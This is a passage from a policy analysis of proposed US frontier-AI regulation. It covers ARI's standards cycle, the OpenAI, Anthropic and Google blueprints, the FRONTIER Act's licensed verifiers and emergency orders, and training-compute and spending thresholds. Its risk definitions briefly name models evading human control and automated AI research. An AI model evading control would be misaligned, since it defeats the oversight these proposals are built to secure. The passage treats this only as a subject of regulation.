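Liu argues that voluntary standards can become binding without a new statute, citing NIST's cybersecurity framework as an example. NIST published it in 2014 as optional guidance. In 2016 officials rewrote the yearly security audits of federal agencies to match its categories. The next year an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying the framework, and agencies that did badly risked losing funding for computer systems. Contractors then adopted it, and states including Ohio and Utah gave companies that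 followed it a defense against lawsuits over data breaches. It is still voluntary for most private infrastructure.

The same could happen with AI because the government is a large customer. Liu contrasts this with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which also began as voluntary principles in 2012. The government had no comparable leverage over companies such as Facebook, and a 2015 draft bill to enforce the principles had no sponsors. But auditors, contractors and state legislatures cannot build on an AI standard unless it is public, as NIST's cybersecurity framework was.

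| AI standard | Who writes it | Can the public read it? | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's framework | The company | Yes, with redactions | State laws require large developers to follow it |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts | Yes | Signatories can use it to show compliance |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Yes | Presumption of conformity |
| Review under Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Not as of September 2026 | None in law |

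### ARI's cycle of binding standards

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation published a plan to turn developers' frameworks into binding federal standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. It would apply to models they use internally as well as those they release. The cycle has four steps:

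1. Each developer publishes a framework covering five risks: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, which includes loss of control. For each risk it explains how it tests, which results require action and when it will notify the government.
2. The regulator compares the frameworks and sets minimum standards. It also uses technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and the results of earlier examinations.
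3. Government examiners carry out both a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment of each developer. One team tests the models, while another inspects the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams of supervisors at the largest banks.
4. The findings go into the next round of standards. The regulator may change the technical requirements, but the public must never have a smaller margin of safety than before.

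Like the 1990 air-toxics law, this approach treats what companies already achieve as evidence of what is feasible. But Congress gave EPA a formula for the floor, while ARI leaves the floor to the regulator's independent judgment. A regulator can therefore demand more than any developer now does, or less than the best one does, and in the second case an outsider would have trouble proving the standard too weak. ARI does not specify how long each cycle should last, which matters a great deal when developers release new models every few months.

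The rule that safety margins never fall would stop companies from backsliding, but to apply it the regulator must be able to tell whether a new method is as safe as the old one. If it cannot measure the margin, it may keep outdated tests because nobody can prove that dropping them is harmless.

If a danger appeared between cycles, senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Developers would also report how far AI has automated their own research, both quarterly and within four business days of any major change, so the regulator can see whether AI is advancing too fast for its standards to keep up. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed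 it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that Congress first adopt what the three state laws have in common, including published frameworks, incident reports and yearly compliance audits, and override state laws on the same risks. Congress would then make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly and give it access to classified computers.

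Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish both the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Assessors certified by CAISI would also make periodic checks, starting with checks on progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

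Khan objects that these duties have to come in sequence and depend on prerequisites the list leaves out. There are no agreed methods for measuring self-improvement or loss of control, and there are hardly any qualified assessors. If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI was ready, working state rules would disappear before the federal ones functioned. OpenAI proposes overriding them only once the federal framework is "in place", but a statute can be in place years before the agency can carry it out. The blueprint gives no date for CAISI to be ready and names nobody to decide when it is.

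The rule for a late evaluation creates the opposite incentive from the 60-day wait in clause 5 of the Sample Act. Because the developer receives automatic permission if CAISI is late, it gains from the delay and has less reason to help CAISI finish. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. OpenAI's concern is legitimate, since an understaffed agency could hold up a useful model indefinitely without a time limit, but an extension with a firm end date would address most of it.

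### Where Anthropic and Google differ

Anthropic and Google also published plans in June. Anthropic (2026) sets a lower computing threshold in its Advanced AI Framework and wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases. Within six months of enactment, each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's own risk report. An agency could then act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator lacked independence or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

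That last condition is a harm-based standard. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to airplanes and wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. But Anthropic puts no number on "significant" comparable to aviation's one in a billion, so the word is as open to dispute as "warrants regulation" in clause 1. One of Anthropic's options for limiting the agency's discretion would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, leaving the hardest judgment to the developer and its evaluator.

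Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Auditors would carry out only compliance audits at first, then audit against substantive standards once the regulator had adopted some. Audit reports would be confidential, and a company could respond to findings before the auditor completed the report.

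| | ARI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | The most capable models | 10^25 operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | 10^26 operations at first, then a capability test |
| Who sets the standard | Federal regulator | CAISI | Mainly the developer, with public review by an evaluator | Private body under federal oversight |
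| Who checks | Government examiners | CAISI, auditors and certified assessors | Independent evaluators | Independent auditors |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, with court review | No | Yes, in several possible forms | Not spelled out |
| State laws on the same risks | May be stricter | Overridden | Overridden only by an equally strong federal law | Federal government should lead |

Google's model has attracted interest in the White House. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body in July, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan of this type. In November the industry coalition Chamber of Progress urged the new Congress to act, according to Dille (2026) in *Tech policy coalition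 calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

### Capture by industry

If regulators build standards from what developers already do, developers may end up writing their own rules. Khan thinks the greatest danger lies in the benchmarks, because whoever defines the test for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. Even a neutral law would in effect be written by the industry if it relied on the industry's benchmarks. Google's plan is especially open to this objection, since companies would fund the regulator and have representatives on its board.

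Google replies that independent directors would sit beside them and that a federal agency would have the final veto. The veto helps only if the agency knows enough to use it. ARI gives a better answer, in which companies supply evidence but the government alone decides what the standard requires. Khan would add published methods, independent validation and a public comment period before each change.

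The air-toxics law also shows how a legislature can base a standard on an industry's own practice without letting the industry negotiate the result. EPA had to calculate the floor from plant data, and its opponents could check the calculation. In 2007 a federal appeals court threw out the standards for brick kilns because they did not reflect what the best performers had achieved. AI regulators can't yet calculate a floor this way, but they could publish the practices they compared and explain why they rejected any stricter one.

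Politicians can capture a standards body too. CAISI is nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If a president's staff can influence a model's test results, moving the work from industry to government does not by itself make the work independent. EPA's repeated reversals on mercury suggest a clear statutory test would offer some protection.

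### Whether the government has the expertise

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Khan reads a draft House bill as implying funding of about $100 million a year. Testing a model costs fairly little compared with training one, so Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring specialists, whom industry pays far more. OpenAI recommends faster hiring rules, but these would not close the pay gap. They would also bring in people who may soon return to the companies they examined, so Khan wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

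Google proposes a private regulator that can pay market salaries, which would make hiring easier but increase the risk of capture. The government could instead pay a few specialists properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations despite underinvestment, which suggests that a small public team can do good work when it has support. Similarly, the EPA needed to measure emissions and recognise which plants did best, but it did not need to be better than industry at running a chemical plant.

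There are so few frontier developers that averaging their practices is a poor way to set a standard, but their small number also makes them much easier to examine. Khan argues that with about five companies, government assessors could be faster to set up and easier to keep independent than a private industry of certified assessors. ARI would also start with government examiners, and bring in licensed private verifiers only after officials certify that enough qualified ones exist. It expects that as examinations increase, the government will run short of staff before it runs short of expertise. Even after private verifiers start work, ARI would have the government keep doing some examinations in every field, so that its staff could still tell when a verifier had got one wrong.

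## Licensing outside verifiers: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would leave the hardest judgments about frontier AI to government-licensed private verifiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. Trahan announced an updated version in November, but the most recent full text is the July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

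### Three tiers of developers

The bill would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would sort these companies into tiers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates. The duties are cumulative, so a company in the highest tier has all of them.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
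|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Release reports and incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier |

The duties in the lowest tier resemble those in the state laws, but the bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The definition covers any loss of control over a frontier model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no harm follows. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this definition if the main model had passed the computing threshold.

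A large developer would also have to publish a framework and follow it. The framework would have to meet minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That would go well beyond the state laws. But the section that creates the duty does not mention the minimum requirements, so a company could argue that they do not bind it.

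Each year the developer would hire an outside auditor to report whether it had "substantially complied" with its own framework. The auditor would need technical competence but no license. As in Illinois, the auditor would have to be financially independent of the developer and could read its unredacted records, though the developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises and could restrict note-taking.

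Only the very large developers would also need a verifier to judge whether their frameworks, governance and safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophic risk

The verifier tests whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to harm on the scale set in S.B. 53 (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes (such as a cyberattack) without human oversight, or evading control.

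For example, a verifier might expect a model to bring benefits worth $200 billion and estimate a 1% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% would prevent $45 billion in expected losses, but the definition does not require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. Under a better test, the verifier would also check whether each further safeguard is worth its cost.

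The answer also depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. A second verifier who put the chance of disaster at 10% would calculate an expected loss of $500 billion and reject the same model. The bill does not specify whose benefits count, or whether to compare the model with no model or with a safer one already on sale. A choice of this kind determined the answer in the mercury case. These choices are as much political as technical, and courts may object to leaving them to a private body.

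There is a reasonable case for counting benefits, though, because a rule based only on risk could forbid a model that would save many lives while posing a tiny risk, much as the 1970 air-toxics law seemed to require zero emissions of some chemicals.

### One assessment cycle

The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. In a hypothetical case, the verifier reports on 1 March 2029 that a developer's safeguards do not stop amateurs from getting help with an attack on a power grid, and recommends a stricter filter.

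| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| By 15 March | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do |
| By 22 March | The verifier gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By 31 March | The developer files the opinion and a summary of the findings with the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |
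| By 1 September | The verifier sends its next report |

Because the report would go to the developer and the government at the same time, the developer would have less chance to soften the findings before the government sees them. If a new capability made an earlier "adequate" finding wrong, the verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The developer and the verifier would then each have seven days to respond. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to check the findings.

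If the verifier concluded in its 22 March opinion that the developer's plan was inadequate, the developer could apparently keep selling the model. The bill provides fines for failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access or missing a filing, but not for receiving an adverse opinion. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill part of this gap, though the phrase may refer only to corrective action by verifiers.

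The developer would not have to publish the opinion either. The public could learn in March that the verifier had found a weakness, but never learn that the verifier thought the remedy inadequate. Clause 4 of the Sample Act is much stricter because it bars a large developer from releasing a model until the verifier approves its safeguards.

### Emergency orders

A verifier that believed the failure posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This power would cover frontier developers in every tier.

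The first step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to allow it. The order would take effect when the developer received it, and the developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

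The order would lapse 45 days after it began or seven days after that ruling, whichever came first. If the developer asked for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary ruled on day 40, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

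Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. Under ARI's plan, the government would need a court's approval after 72 hours.

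The bill would also make an order harder to evade by extending it to fine-tuned copies of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster itself, so the Secretary might be able to suspend any model that poses such a risk today, even if its verifier had found that its benefits outweigh the risk. A developer would argue that "imminent" must require more than that, and a court would have to decide.

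These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from informal restrictions like those Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June. But the protection would cover only restrictions made on that ground, so an official could try to avoid it by citing a different reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign users.

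### Fines and state laws

Most other violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continued. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with the state laws' maximum of $1 million for a first violation. Unlike the state fines, the daily fines would also apply to the smallest frontier developers. Operating without registration would carry a fine of $10,000 a day. A verifier that broke the rules would lose its license, but the bill sets no fine for it.

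In exchange, the states would lose most of their frontier AI laws. No state could "adopt or enforce" a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. States could still protect children, apply general laws and decide what AI their agencies buy. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal reports and could sue developers for breaking the act.

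The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. But California's S.B. 53 is already in force, so the state could argue that its obligations are not "new". Congress could remove that doubt by naming the laws in the statute.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to the preemption and says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second criticism is partly too harsh, because any member of the public, including an employee, could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the employee would have no protection against being fired. California's and Illinois' whistleblower protections might survive, since they do not clearly fall within the three subjects the bill preempts.

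### A timetable with one date missing

This timetable assumes that the president signs the July text on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Preemption, emergency powers and the duty to publish release reports begin |
| 30 June 2027 | Rules on frameworks and on licensing verifiers are due, and so is the channel for incident reports |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must have published frameworks, hired auditors and registered |
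| No fixed date | The Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on a client |
| One year after that license | Very large developers must have hired a verifier |

If the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier on 1 October 2027, very large developers would have until 1 October 2028 to hire one. If a developer hired its verifier on the last day, the verifier's first report would be due by about 1 April 2029, which is 27 months after enactment.

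If the Under Secretary never licensed a verifier, the duty would never start. The bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a license, and it has no default duty that applies if no verifier is licensed. Even if everyone acted in good faith, a careful Under Secretary might reject every applicant, because testing methods are immature and a license requires a finding that "every element" of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation in the models it assesses.

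An official who disliked the scheme could delay it by moving slowly. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the office rests on a single line in the definitions. The bill authorizes no money for the office apart from fees that cover the cost of registration, yet the office would have 180 days to write several sets of rules and take public comments on them.

The gap matters more because preemption would begin immediately. If preemption covers S.B. 53, California could not enforce its framework rules during 2027, and the federal framework duty would not begin until 2028. Incident reporting could also lapse for up to six months, until the federal channel opened. States could not require their own adequacy assessments even if no verifier ever received a license.

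Khan warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint. One fix would be to let states enforce their rules on each subject until the matching federal duty takes effect.

### From regulatory markets to a bill

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and traces its licensed verifiers to "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed for AI in April 2023. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one, so the regulators compete to find better or cheaper methods. The government monitors the results and revokes the license of any regulator that fails.

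For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometers and let each private regulator decide how to test its clients' cars. Crash data would soon show which regulators were doing a good job.

The FRONTIER Act follows much of this design, but its verifiers are weaker because they can only recommend changes, not order them. The outcome is also much harder to observe. If a careless verifier approved a developer whose models had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of no disaster in ten years would still be about 90%, and the verifier would probably have a perfect record. King expects track records to give verifiers an incentive for excellence, but it might take decades for developers to learn from those records which verifiers were careful. They would learn much sooner which ones were fast and cheap.

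Obernolte and Trahan first proposed the verifiers in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that they released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's other subjects, which include fraud, education and the energy use of data centers. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's preemption clause, which for three years would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models.

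The July bill changed several parts of the draft:

- Preemption now covers only the three subjects that the bill itself regulates, although it no longer expires.
- The most intensive scrutiny falls only on the very largest developers.
- The new Under Secretary runs the verification scheme. The draft had given CAISI a role in it and authorized $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029.
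- The protections for whistleblowers are gone.

Some critics changed their minds. According to King, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "net-negative as written" but the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. The narrower preemption is better for the states, but the loss of CAISI's money and staff makes verification less likely ever to start.

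### Verifiers chosen and paid by developers

A very large developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. In the earlier example, one verifier thought a disaster had a 1% chance and approved the model, while another thought 10% and rejected it. The developer has an obvious reason to hire the first, even though both could be sincere. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) draws on financial auditing to argue that without truly independent verification and records made at the time, oversight under the bill would begin too late.

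Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan instead assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then cut their emissions.

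The bill has some protection against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could have another verifier repeat an assessment, much like the rechecks in Gujarat. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to report every weakness they see.

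That threat works only if somebody discovers the failure, and the Under Secretary would have few staff to look for it. The statute also forbids developers from tying a compliance auditor's fee to the result, but it leaves verifiers' fees to the rules. Congress could extend the ban to verifiers and let the Under Secretary assign them and pay them from a fund that developers finance. Developers would lose the freedom to pick a verifier who understands their systems, but the Gujarat results suggest that the change would be worth it.

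### A market that does not exist yet

In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan criticized OpenAI's blueprint because qualified assessors are in short supply. The shortage is a bigger problem for the FRONTIER Act, because verifiers would have to judge whole safety programs. King replies that the law would create a market for verifiers by drawing in former engineers from AI companies, insurance specialists and people from the world's AI safety institutes. Verifiers could also subcontract specialized work, so one firm would not need expertise in both bioweapons and cyberattacks.

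Demand for verifiers would probably lead some people to start verification businesses. But the Under Secretary must determine that each verifier is independent of the AI industry, and the people who know the work best mostly come from that industry. With perhaps five potential clients in the country, a verifier might also earn most of its income from one developer and be afraid of losing that client.

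Verifiers could also be scarce at first. A single license would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if that verifier could serve only one of them. The others would depend on the Under Secretary licensing more verifiers before the year ended. The Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year, so Congress would learn about a shortage but would not have to act on it.

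### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model caused $2 billion in damage but hurt nobody, the verifier would owe nothing, even if the verifier had deliberately hidden the danger.

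Verifiers probably need some immunity. A small firm could not insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster, and few people would start one if a single mistake could bankrupt them. But complete immunity for careless work removes one of the few private incentives for care, and verifiers already have a reason to please their clients. A cap on damages, perhaps at several times the verifier's yearly fees, would keep some of that incentive and still let verifiers buy insurance. The immunity would not cover developers, whom victims could still sue.

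### Companies that spend billions and earn little

A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, and so avoid the adequacy assessment. A developer that spent $12 billion over three years and earned $40 million would fall below even the revenue limit for *large* developers, so it would need neither a framework nor an audit. Such a company might use its best models only internally, where the public would know least about them.

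King recommends that meeting either test should be enough. This would close the gap, but it would also put a company with $5 billion in revenue from other businesses into the top tier if it trained one modest frontier model. A spending test alone might be better, since a developer's AI spending seems a closer guide to what its models can do than its revenue. The Under Secretary could not fix the problem by rule, because the bill only allows the thresholds to be raised.

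### Where the bill stands

The House referred the July bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which lists three sponsors from each party. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside safety reviews that month, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

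The vote did not come in September. On 16 September, Brett Guthrie, chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, said it might have to wait until the next year because "a bill of that magnitude needs work" (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of her updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July bill will likely lapse in January, so the updated text is the more likely starting point for the new Congress.

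## Choosing what starts a duty and whom it covers

A staged law must specify what starts a duty and who must obey it, and these can depend on different facts. Clause 4 of the Sample Act starts six months after the Institute publishes its standard, and it binds developers with a large enough training run and enough revenue. The choice of trigger creates two gaps in the FRONTIER Act. Its strictest duty begins only after an official licenses a verifier, and that duty does not cover any company that spends billions but earns little.

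Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging such facts by when a developer can learn them, how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can check them. The last test is easy to neglect. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software, but lets each employer decide whether its software falls under the rule. Wright and colleagues (2024) looked at 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Outsiders could not tell whether the rest were breaking the law or were not covered by it.

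| Trigger | When the developer knows | Who can check | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | On enactment | Anyone | It arrives whatever the evidence shows |
| Training compute | Before training | The developer and whoever runs the data center | It misses efficient models and catches outdated ones |
| Company size | When it sets a budget or closes its accounts | Auditors and tax authorities | It misses small, capable developers |
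| Tested capability | After at least some training | Anyone with full access to the model | Tests miss abilities, or nobody runs them |
| Incident | After something goes wrong | The developer, sometimes the victim | It comes late or goes unreported |
| Condition, such as a finished standard | When somebody else finishes the work | Anyone | It may never happen |

A fixed start date suits a duty that makes sense whatever a study finds, such as publishing a framework. Making a duty depend on a condition protects companies from having to do something nobody yet knows how to do, but it also lets whoever controls the condition decide whether the duty ever starts. For example, if the Institute never finished its standard, the duty in clause 4 would never start.

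If an incident starts the duty, nobody has to predict the danger. But the government usually learns of an incident from the company that the new duty would burden. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low reporting even where reports are compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and they expect reporting to work best when the reporter also wants the problem solved. A company has a reason not to report if doing so would impose a costly duty on it alone. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting one developer's incident start the duty for every large developer, so that the company that reports is no worse off than its competitors.

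### A model just under the limit

Take a model with 400 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses to process each piece of text) and 40 trillion tokens of training text, a token being a word or part of one. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes about

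6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is 4% below a limit of 10^26.

This counts only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. If post-training adds 10%, the total is 1.056 × 10^26, and the model crosses the limit if the law counts post-training. California's S.B. 53 counts it because its definition includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

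The answer is less clear for other computing. Each row below starts from the same 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

| What else the law might count | Extra operations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training that adds 10% | 9.6 × 10^24 | 1.056 × 10^26 |
| Repeating 5% of the run after a crash | 4.8 × 10^24 | 1.008 × 10^26 |
| Having a model with a trillion active parameters write 5 trillion of the tokens | 10^25 | 1.06 × 10^26 |

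The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts computing used to generate synthetic training text, while S.B. 53 does not mention it, so two laws with the same computing threshold could classify the same model differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect developers to exploit such ambiguities to stay just below a threshold. Regulators would then have to audit training records, which would cost money without directly improving safety.

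Outsiders have trouble checking the total computing used to train a model. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI looks for models that score as well as ones known to exceed 10^25 operations and estimates the computing used to train them. This method is sensible for research, but a regulator could not rely on it to identify a model that performs well with unusually little computing.

### Better algorithms and more computing at the time of use

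As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given level of performance with less training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), new post-training methods cut the pretraining needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining could instead spend $20 million, with $2 million going to post-training in both cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks despite using less training compute.

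If the model in the worked example needed only a tenth of its pretraining and the same post-training, its total would fall to about 1.9 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the limit, with no loss of capability. Developers can also start from somebody else's model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for pretraining, and that distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) can keep a capable model below a limit.

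A fixed limit also covers more models as chips get cheaper and training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, compared with the eighteen or so that CSIS reported for May 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November 2026 that a limit of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models near 10^27. His objection is sound against a limit used alone, but weaker against Anthropic's June plan, which adds a test of revenue or research spending.

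A threshold based on training compute leaves out the computing done when a model is used, whatever number is chosen. Suppose a model finds a way into a network in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who pays for 100 of them has a 99.4% chance of at least one success, with no change in training compute, and a successful break-in is easy to recognize. Models can also reason for longer before they answer, or work in teams. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of such methods. It finds that the American, European and British thresholds it surveyed ignore computing at the time of use.

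Regulators could instead monitor how people use models. Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and judges that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. But he finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Controls at a cloud company also become much less effective once people can download the model's weights.

Ansari concludes that training compute works best as a first filter, as do Bommasani and colleagues. The AI Act uses compute in nearly this way. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also consider test results, the size of the training data or a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the compute threshold. These powers cover the efficient model in the example, but only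 if somebody notices it.

### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover companies. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, so nobody would need to count operations. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025, so the leading developers would be far above that threshold.

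They argue mainly that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so a legislature would seldom need to revise the trigger, and that some dangers do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a better training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a computing limit. American law often regulates banks and insurers as institutions for similar reasons, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

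Bommasani and colleagues caution against the usual measures of company size. Developers of powerful models can have few employees, while a huge retailer that is only experimenting with AI would exceed most revenue thresholds. A threshold based only on AI spending would avoid covering the retailer but could still miss small developers, and DeepSeek's success suggests that they matter. In the AGORA text of S.B. 53, the legislature finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

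The sample clause also has to define which spending counts. It covers work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could describe its research more modestly to avoid being counted. But accountants are used to such disputes, and a company cannot easily disguise $5 billion of spending as $900 million.

A test that combines spending and computing may be better than either alone. S.B. 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, would cover a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over twelve months and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill because it could slow AI development, partly by capping the share of computing that covered developers use for research. For a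 duty that heavy, missing a small developer is probably a smaller mistake than covering dozens of harmless ones. For a light duty such as reporting incidents, it makes more sense to cover every developer above the computing limit, regardless of spending.

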